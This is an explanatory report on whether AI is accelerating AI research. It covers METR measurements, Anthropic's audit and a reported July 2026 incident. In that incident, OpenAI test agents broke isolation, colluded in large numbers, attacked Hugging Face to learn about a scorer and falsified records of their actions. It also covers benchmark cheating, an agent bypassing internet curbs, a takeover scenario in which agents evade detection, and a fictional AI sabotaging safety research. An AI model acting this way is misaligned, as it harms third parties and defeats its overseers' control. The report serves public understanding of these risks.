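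Anthropic also tried to test models' research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5 in 51% of cases and the one from Mythos Preview, which came five months later, in 64%.

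The test made it easier for the models to win because it used moments when the researcher was already known to have gone wrong. When Anthropic repeated it on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Together the two results suggest that AI would be useful as a second opinion, but that a laboratory would lose a lot by letting it make every decision.

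A more independent check would be to give AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers and ask the researchers who wrote them to judge the results. If the agents did all the engineering but the researchers rejected their answers, that would suggest that AI can carry out a project but lacks the judgement needed to produce a worthwhile answer. The researchers are best placed to notice when an answer misses the point, but they may judge a rival answer to their own question too harshly, so the test would need more than a couple of papers.

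In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam, a technology writer who doubts that an intelligence explosion has begun, interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. But OpenAI reports that its agents' success rates on researchers' requests generally rose between January and July, excluding sessions whose outcome it couldn't determine. Neither finding is a reliable measure of research progress. Researchers give the agents harder work as they come to trust them, which can hold the success rate down even as the agents improve.

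### Why METR's time horizon no longer settles arguments

For several years people answered questions about the speed of AI progress by pointing to METR's time horizon. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. It collects tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has skilled people do them to find out how long each one takes.
2. It has an AI attempt the same tasks several times.
3. It fits a curve to the results, which shows how the AI's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.
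4. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A simple version of the curve shows how this works. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the time horizon,

chance of success = *h* ÷ (*h* + *t*)

A model with a four-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. These figures assume a fixed rate at which success falls as tasks get longer, though METR estimates that rate too. According to Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the best models in 2023 could fix simple bugs that take a person a few minutes, and by 2026 they could build a complete software library, which takes a person eight hours or more. The horizon used to double every seven months and has recently doubled about every four.

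Wiblin warns against reading too much into these figures even where they are accurate. The people METR timed had never seen the code before, and someone who worked with it every day might need only a tenth of the time. By METR's rule of thumb, a model with an average success rate of 50% does about a third of the tasks every time, a third some of the time and a third never. A company can let the AI retry the tasks it sometimes fails, but it still needs a person for the third it never does. Software engineering is also a shrinking part of what researchers at AI companies do, because AI has taken over so much of it.

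The measurements then became unreliable because METR has few very long tasks. With its current set, it regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. If it had ten tasks that take a person 16 hours, a model that succeeded at five of them would have a horizon of 16 hours on the simple curve. Success at seven would raise that to 37 hours, and success at nine to 144. Four extra successes due to luck would therefore look like more than three doublings, or about a year of progress.

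Cheating can make it worse. Suppose a model does four of those ten tasks honestly and passes another five by exploiting flaws in the tests. The simple curve gives a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counts those five as failures, and 144 hours if it counts them as successes. At one doubling every four months, the difference equals about 15 months of progress, so a sceptic and an enthusiast could cite different horizons from the same evaluation.

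The low figure of 11 hours seems closer to what an employer would care about, since a model that passes a test by cheating hasn't done the job. But the model might have been able to do the task without cheating, so 11 hours could understate its ability. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but when it measured how fast Anthropic was progressing that autumn, it based its main estimate on a broad index of benchmark scores instead.

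### When one part speeds up and the rest doesn't

The main argument against a research explosion is arithmetical. Suppose coding takes up 40% of research time and AI makes it 20 times faster. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the whole speeds up by

1 ÷ (0.60 + 0.40 ÷ 20) = 1 ÷ 0.62 = 1.6 times

If AI wrote the code instantly, the figure would rise only to 1.67. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and clinical trials limit a drug company's speed in the same way. At Anthropic, human review already became the new bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

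People who expect an explosion reply that AI can take over the other parts too. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed code change, and estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website. The table divides the remaining 60% of research into running and analysing experiments (40%) and choosing what to try (20%), and shows what happens as AI speeds up each part. The shares are made up for illustration.

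| Coding | Running and analysing experiments | Choosing what to try | Research as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20x | No faster | No faster | 1.6x |
| 20x | 5x | No faster | 3.3x |
| 20x | 20x | No faster | 4.2x |
| 20x | 20x | 5x | 12.5x |

In the third row, people still make all the judgement calls, which are a fifth of the work, so research can't go more than five times as fast, however good AI gets at everything else. Anthropic thinks this limit matters less than it seems, because great new ideas in AI come years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is probably right about how the field has advanced so far. It is less clear that judgement is only a fifth of the work, since somebody has to decide which of a thousand cheap experiments to follow up with an expensive one.

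Computing power also limits the pace of research, because a team with ideas for twenty experiments but enough chips for two can run only two. OpenAI expects computing power to become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. It also says the tasks AI does worst will take up a growing share of its researchers' time.

The same arithmetic helps explain the claims from Anthropic's staff. If AI makes people 12 times faster at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest, they finish the whole about twice as fast. Employees could be honestly describing only the part of their work that AI speeds up.

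A one-off speed-up also differs from one that feeds on itself. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, writing for METR in July 2026, discussed a new economic model of whether the feedback could become strong enough to keep progress accelerating. The result of any such model depends mainly on whether AI improves research faster than research gets harder. If each new generation of AI makes researchers 25% faster but takes 50% more work to develop than the last, each wait will be 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2 times as long as the one before, and progress will slow down even though AI is helping. If each generation takes only 10% more work, each wait will be 1.1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.88 times as long, and progress will speed up.

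Evidence that AI helps researchers is not enough to show that an intelligence explosion has begun. We would also need to know how much harder each advance is than the last, and AI companies keep most of the relevant data secret.

### Has Anthropic's pace doubled?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, refers to a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and the company has used a sustained doubling of the pace as its threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace.

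Anthropic was less sure in private. Brinsa reports that an unpublished version of the same document gave a central estimate of the speed-up just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read that version and used one of the main indicators to calculate a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which is hard to dispute.

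METR's staff then did their own study, spending 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about 15 people and examined data on computing, staffing and unreleased models. METR published the findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on dozens of benchmarks so that it can keep rising after any one of them is saturated. Since October 2025, the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95%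 confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from every developer, the factor fell to 1.4. This might mean that the index underrated Anthropic's older models, making later growth look steeper than it was. It might also mean that other companies tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

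Faster progress could have causes other than AI. When Mythos Preview appeared in the spring, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large and unrepeatable increase in training compute might explain the faster progress. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. A new method can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. The cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which people invented.

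METR could check the first explanation because it saw the company's records, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses METR's uncertainty about that figure. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold may therefore depend on whether it counts the whole acceleration or only AI's share.

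Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's policy, the company already appears to have passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a more cautious reply, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy.

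The work's biggest weakness is that outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That argument is reasonable, though Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping this information from competitors.

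METR's conclusion is somewhat more credible because it surprised the people who reached it. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi barely changed his mind, since the companies had been saying much the same for months. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, which goes well beyond what METR found. METR's interviewees said that research still advances mainly with AI as an assistant, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study and has little confidence in that conclusion.

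### What would settle it

If independent auditors confirmed a sustained rise in the rate of progress that extra computing power didn't explain, that would be strong evidence that AI is accelerating its own development. METR's assessment comes closer to this than anything before it. But it covers one company and about a year, and the acceleration is much easier to see if one includes models the public can't use. Without the newest of these models, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration factor of 1.7.

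That last problem should partly resolve with time. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October 2026. If it releases them, or successors built on them, Epoch and others can test whether the scores match. A second group of auditors with the same access could check whether METR drew the right conclusions from the evidence that Anthropic redacted. The auditors should also count the computing used for experiments, because a laboratory that runs twice as many experiments on twice as many chips hasn't become more efficient.

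They would also need to look beyond benchmarks. The index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI companies improve their models fastest on those. If Anthropic's models were also improving twice as fast as before at running shops, or at producing research that experts on the same question would accept, it would be much harder to dismiss the acceleration as models only getting better at benchmarks.

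If a doubling lasted through 2027 and passed these checks, sceptics about speed should take it very seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor could still say that people were directing the research and that society would adapt at its usual pace, but they would have one less reason to expect decades of gradual progress. But if Claude writes nearly all of Anthropic's code by the end of 2027 and the index has returned to its old rate of growth, people who expected research to accelerate sharply will have to explain why the time saved on coding didn't keep the index growing faster.

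## Did the July 2026 Hugging Face attack change minds?

METR's auditors spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and could still say only roughly how fast its research was speeding up. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers, without being told to. A break-in is much easier to understand than a change in research speed, and this one is a good test of whether a frightening event can settle the argument over AI's dangers.

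### Smoke without an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk, argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that no event would serve as a fire alarm for AGI. He starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

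Yudkowsky thinks the students who were with other people were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, because most alarms are false, but it removes that fear because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

He expects AI to produce many warning signs, all of them open to dispute. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier than they had thought. Even inventors can miss the signs. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot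 that puts away the dishes without breaking any, much the same task that Barnett later included in his bet.

Katja Grace, who also ran the survey of 1,580 AI researchers, doubts that alarms work this way even for fires. Grace (2021) describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang, and the people sitting with actors still didn't leave. When a Woolworths shop burned in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant, where some diners had apparently wanted to finish their meals. She thinks people usually escape danger as evidence and discussion slowly build up, and that the few who speak up early, despite the embarrassment, make it easier for the rest. In her view, fear of looking silly slows this process but doesn't stop it.

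A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the LessWrong copy of Grace's essay, asked how Covid had become so bad if people respond to accumulating warnings. The objection is strong because concern could grow the way Grace describes and still grow too slowly to help. She admits that the process doesn't look obviously adequate.

The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, from a fire alarm, a sign that everyone agrees means AGI is close. The July attack was a warning shot, so it wasn't quite the kind of event Yudkowsky had in mind. If he is right about how people respond to signs of danger, most people should have found a reason not to act, whereas if Grace is right, some should have responded a little and made it easier for others to follow.

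### What the agents did

Two reports published on 26 August outline what happened: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. It meant to keep the agents offline and apart from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and cooperated on ways to cheat. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent had already broken into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform for AI. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

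The agents were mainly looking for information about the test's automatic scorer, rather than the answers, which they had already worked out how to produce. They expected the scorer to disqualify anyone who had cheated, but it made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their results.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

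### The people who moved

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed his tone the most. He called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 29 July he told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander finds Altman's surprise baffling, because Altman has read the literature on AI risk, in which agents breaking out to get a better score is about the most predictable event. Alexander would have trusted him more if he had been less surprised.

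OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company also paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. These delays disrupted OpenAI's work enough to make it unlikely that the company had staged or welcomed the incident for publicity. But they were short, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 44 days after admitting that its agents were responsible.

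In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI blogger Zvi says that before the attack he would have called it premature to force companies to slow down. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI in particular might have to stop and fix severe problems with how its models behave.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, lists five things she had got wrong. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately. She hadn't expected hundreds to work as a team, or some of them to give up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scorer worked. She also hadn't expected them to put so much effort into falsifying the records of their actions. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, she writes, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

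Cotra describes a takeover in which agents would first run a hidden operation inside an AI company, then bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents would come to control it, and by then governments might depend on its systems too. She thinks leading models will probably be capable of the first step within six months, by about the end of February 2027. The 50% is an impression on an undefined scale, and the later steps are much more speculative than the first. Her date is more useful because researchers can test whether agents can keep such an operation hidden.

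Altman had publicly favoured fast development, but Zvi and Cotra were worried about AI long before July. People who already believe in a danger can be shocked by how soon it appears without changing their minds about whether it is real.

### Sceptics and what they made of it

The economist Tyler Cowen took some comfort from how little harm the attack did. Alexander compares this to a patient diagnosed with early cancer who decides it can't be serious because the first symptom is a mild cough. The comparison is partly fair, because small harm from one incident is only weak evidence about later ones, especially when the agents weren't trying to cause damage and future models will be more capable. But Cowen can reasonably give it some weight. If ten more attacks did as little harm, people who had expected disaster should start to doubt that it's coming.

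Other sceptics could keep their positions because they had never denied that such a thing could happen:

- **Steven Pinker** objects to talk of extinction, not to warnings about cyberattacks, and he hadn't changed that view by November.
- **Yann LeCun**, a pioneer of neural networks, mainly doubts what language models can become. In September he told the French magazine Alliancy that they were not a viable path to human-level intelligence, and a successful break-in doesn't contradict that.
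- **Gary Marcus** had been warning about progress without better alignment for some time, so on danger he had nothing to concede.

Narayanan and Kapoor have more to explain, because their optimism about control in *AI as Normal Technology* rests partly on ordinary precautions, such as giving a system only the access it needs. They could reasonably say that OpenAI took too few of those precautions, but OpenAI has more money and expertise than almost any organisation that will run AI agents. If it can't manage such precautions under competitive pressure, it is hard to be confident that a hospital or a water company will.

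Some members of the public dismissed the attack. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collects the replies its author got on Bluesky. Some called the attack a marketing stunt. Others said that software has no intentions, so there was nothing to worry about, or that the models were only imitating hacker stories in their training data. The author, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, answers that a company whose servers are under attack won't care whether the attacker is sentient or where it got the idea. That seems right. If hacker stories in the training data are enough to make a model hack, that is a reason to worry more, because every large model is trained on such stories.

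People with commercial interests also found support for their views in the attack. Hugging Face benefits when developers share their models openly, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, presented the attack as a reason to do so. Safeguards on leading American models had blocked his staff's requests for help, so the staff turned to an open Chinese model. Delangue shared posts that praised the Chinese model's defence as heroic. Alexander points out that it only analysed the records after the agents had completed their theft, and that it didn't identify the agents. On 27 July Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open security tools.

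### A letter that doesn't mention the attack

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories, 1,224 by Zvi's count, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several founders of Anthropic, among them its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

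The letter doesn't mention the attack, though its timing makes it look like a response. The signatories say they worry that companies may soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the results. When Anthropic endorsed the letter, it cited its own June research on that subject.

The pressure had also been growing for months. Axios traces it to three disclosures: Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades, Anthropic's call in June for a way to coordinate a pause, and OpenAI's admission in July. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) describes protesters marching through San Francisco from OpenAI's office on 11 July to demand that every chief executive promise to pause if all the others did. OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face that day, but neither the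 marchers nor OpenAI knew it.

The signatures offer another clue. Zvi reproduces a count by the researcher Andrew Trask, who divided the names on the letter by each company's staff on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's, even though OpenAI's staff were closer to the attack. This suggests that people's earlier beliefs mattered more than the attack did. However, OpenAI's staff may have had more reason to keep quiet, and the staff figures include people who don't work on AI. Some signatories clearly did have the attack in mind. One OpenAI employee wrote that recent events had shown that the company needed to spend more on alignment than it had thought.

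The letter may matter more than the attack for the argument between Yudkowsky and Grace. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, thinks its main purpose was to create common knowledge that the companies would be willing to stop if the others did. Alexander adds that their employees now know their bosses approve of saying so. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm creates this kind of common knowledge. But here it came from a thousand people deciding to speak at once rather than from a single event, and that is closer to Grace's account.

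Nate Soares, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, thought the signatories had been far too mild. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* was more encouraged, and raised his estimate of the chance that governments will agree to slow down, mainly because of the letter.

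### Dangerous agents or careless testing?

Much of the disagreement since July has been about what kind of failure this was, and many security specialists think it was a familiar one. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) concentrates on gaps in monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and getting online, but the people who handled a related problem in early July didn't know how significant that finding was. Pluralsight's *What’s missing from Pacing the Frontier, the open letter about AI development* calls the root cause "almost quaint in its familiarity", because the supposedly isolated environment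 wasn't isolated. A reader of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI hadn't simply unplugged the internet.

The design of the test also contributed. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the attack. OpenAI had in effect given persistent agents impossible tasks and no acceptable way to give up. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

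Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why so many joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the message board once the attack was under way, and that over 90% of them quickly took part. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds and went ahead because it would help the group. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

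Readers who focus on different facts can reasonably draw different conclusions. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI agents are becoming seriously dangerous. If they consider only that agents escaped from a badly secured test, they might think this 80% likely if the view is right and 60% likely if it is wrong, which raises their estimate to 13%. If they consider that hundreds of agents recognised an attack as unauthorised and joined it anyway, they might think this 60% likely if the view is right and 15% likely if it is wrong, which raises their estimate from 10% to 31%. These figures are invented, but they show why the reports published in August should have changed more minds than the first headlines did.

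The outside investigators can't settle the matter because they had six days at OpenAI and, according to Greenblatt's summary, the company's safeguards were outside the agreed scope. Later incidents provide better evidence. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). This makes it harder to blame one careless company, but it also supports those who blame the tests.

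OpenAI then tightened its controls, which should have ended the problem if weak isolation had been the only cause. On 20 September another agent got around the new restrictions during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped most work with its most capable models. The new controls may have been inadequate too. But whether we call this a security problem matters less as it happens more often to companies that are trying to prevent it.

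### Amodei, Zuckerberg and the White House

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace and that governments cooperate globally. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever others did. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman promised to match that commitment and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Neither Amodei nor Musk was a convert, since Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism five weeks before the attack and Musk had signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. Stratechery's *Hugging Face* dismisses Amodei's plan as unrealistic and mostly a bid for political control of AI.

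Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had voluntarily delayed a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter, so the company's leaders evidently disagreed with each other.

The Trump administration had already become more involved before the attack. It started vetting new models because of the Mythos announcement in April, and it made companies restrict their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. On September 29, the Associated Press reported, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord brings the administration closer to Amodei's first step, but the attack was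 only one of several possible reasons for it, and Trump still rejected any slowdown.

### The public and the comparison with Covid

It is much less clear whether the attack changed public opinion. Company employees who sign letters are not a representative sample of the public. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked for several years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023 (11,201 adults), and was 50% in June 2025 (5,023 adults).

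Concern therefore jumped by 14 points in the months after ChatGPT appeared, with no disaster to prompt it, and then stayed level for two years. Against a flat trend, even a small rise would be noticeable. Pew's margin of error for the 2025 survey was about 1.6 points, so the difference between two surveys of that size has to exceed

√(1.6² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.3 points

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. But a rise between June 2025 and the autumn of 2026 wouldn't show that the attack had caused it. The same period includes the Mythos announcement and a great deal of argument about jobs and data centres. To isolate the attack, a pollster would need answers from just before and just after 21 July, preferably to a narrower question about AI systems that act against their developers' instructions. It would also help to ask how many people had heard of Hugging Face.

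In a widely read essay in February 2026, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer predicted a much more sudden change. He compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were worried about a virus and most were carrying on as usual. Covid changed minds very quickly. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and by the end of that month state governments had told most Americans to stay at home.

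Nothing like that followed the July attack, and the differences from Covid help to explain why. Covid cases doubled every few days, officials published the count, and schools and workplaces closed. The agents broke into at least two companies, neither a household name, and daily life carried on as before. The attack was far less serious than the disaster Hinton thinks it will take to convince the public. Shumer may still be right about how recognition will come, since February 2020 also looked calm, but he gives no date, so his prediction can't be shown to be wrong.

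Covid is a less comforting precedent than it might seem for people waiting for such a moment. Recognition came suddenly, but only after the virus had spread around the world, and people still argued bitterly about how dangerous it was. AI might also give less warning. The agents in July weren't trying very hard to hide from people, because they were focused on the scorer. Cotra fears that later agents will hide their actions better and that companies may be tempted to play down what they find, so the next attack could be more serious and attract less attention.

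## AI 2027 checked against events

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives dates for almost everything it predicts, whereas Matt Shumer didn't say when most people would notice AI. The scenario, published on 3 April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates first its programming and then its research. The table lists the main claims and how each one looks in December 2026.

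| When | What happens in the scenario | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents can order a takeaway but bungle many tasks, and few people use them | Right |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain, three to nine months ahead of its rivals, trains a model that is especially good at AI research | Partly right, but no company had such a lead |
| Early 2026 | AI takes over much of the coding and makes progress in AI software 1.5 times as fast as people could alone | Right about coding, uncertain about the speed |
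| Mid-2026 | China sends all its new AI chips to one giant data centre | Wrong, the authors said in August |
| Late 2026 | Mainstream opinion stops expecting the hype to pass | Arguably right |
| Early 2027 | AI fully automates coding, and China steals OpenBrain's model | Not yet due |
| Rest of 2027 | AI improves itself until it far surpasses the best people at every mental task | Not yet due |

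The story then splits into two endings, after OpenBrain's AI seems to be sabotaging safety research and a committee of managers and officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain races on, and in 2030 the AI kills most people with a biological weapon. In the other, it slows down for a few months, which is enough to avoid that outcome. Lifland agrees in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that humanity gets luckier in this second ending than it should expect to.

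People took the scenario seriously partly because of Kokotajlo's forecasting record. In 2021 he described what AI would look like by 2026, and he correctly predicted $100 million training runs and American limits on chip exports. *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, lists some of his errors. He expected the export limits in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, and he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022.

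### A likely year, but not a confident one

The title AI 2027 made the authors look more certain than they were. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland told AXRP that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. That median had moved later by the time they finished, but shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so they mostly kept the dates. Alexander subtitled his post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and Kokotajlo and Lifland described themselves at the launch as "highly uncertain".

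Any story this detailed is bound to be wrong in places. Lifland remembers giving the exact goals that the AI develops a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Leaving out everything unlikely wouldn't have made the story realistic either. If some shocking event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any given month is that it won't happen, but the chance that it happens at some point in two years is

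1 − 0.97^24 = 52%

It is therefore fairer to judge the scenario on its general direction and speed than on whether each scene came true.

### How a pace becomes a date

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027, did its first full check of the scenario in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how far each quantity has moved in reality with how far it moved in the scenario. A pace of 100% means the quantity is moving as fast as in the scenario, and 50% means half as fast.

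Take SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes bugs in real software. The best score was 72% when the authors wrote, and they predicted 85% by mid-2025. The actual figure was 74.5%, so

pace = (74.5 − 72) ÷ (85 − 72) = 2.5 ÷ 13 = 19%

AI had already scored most of the 74.5% before the forecast began, so the gap between that result and the forecast of 85% is a bigger miss than it sounds.

The authors graded 15 predictions, grouped them into categories and averaged the categories. This gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the kind of average, and they settled on roughly 65%. Without the categories, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%, because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. They preferred the lower figure because they were much less sure about what AI could do with a given amount of computing power than about how much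 it would have.

They graded the scenario again on 16 August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70–90% and used it to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project gives the calculation in a footnote:

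(2027 − 2025.25) × (1 ÷ 0.75) + 2025.25 = 2027.58

The scenario covers the 1.75 years from its publication to the start of 2027. At 75% of the pace, the same progress would take 2.33 years, until around the beginning of August 2027. At 60%, it would take 2.92 years, until early March 2028. These dates match the authors' "mid-2027" and "early 2028".

The starting date is more debatable. The February grading mentions March 2027 as the scenario's date for a superhuman coder, and using March makes a noticeable difference:

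| Pace | Counting from January 2027 | Counting from mid-March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | March 2027 | June 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2027 |
| 65% | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| 60% | March 2028 | July 2028 |

A superhuman coder is somewhat more capable than an Automated Coder, so the authors have a reason to use the earlier date. But that choice means "mid-2027" could easily have been "late 2027".

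The calculation also assumes that the pace won't change. In February the authors calculated that, at 65% of the predicted pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which shifted those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### What the authors got right and wrong

AI 2027 did well on AI agents. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and demonstrated it booking a trip, and as in the scenario, few people used it. Coding agents became popular much faster. By September 2025 Claude Code was earning over $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months.

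The authors called the early-2026 passage, "Coding Automation", "very on-point". That seems right about the coding itself, since Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by May. The claim that AI was making software progress 1.5 times as fast is harder to check, because the authors can only estimate that figure.

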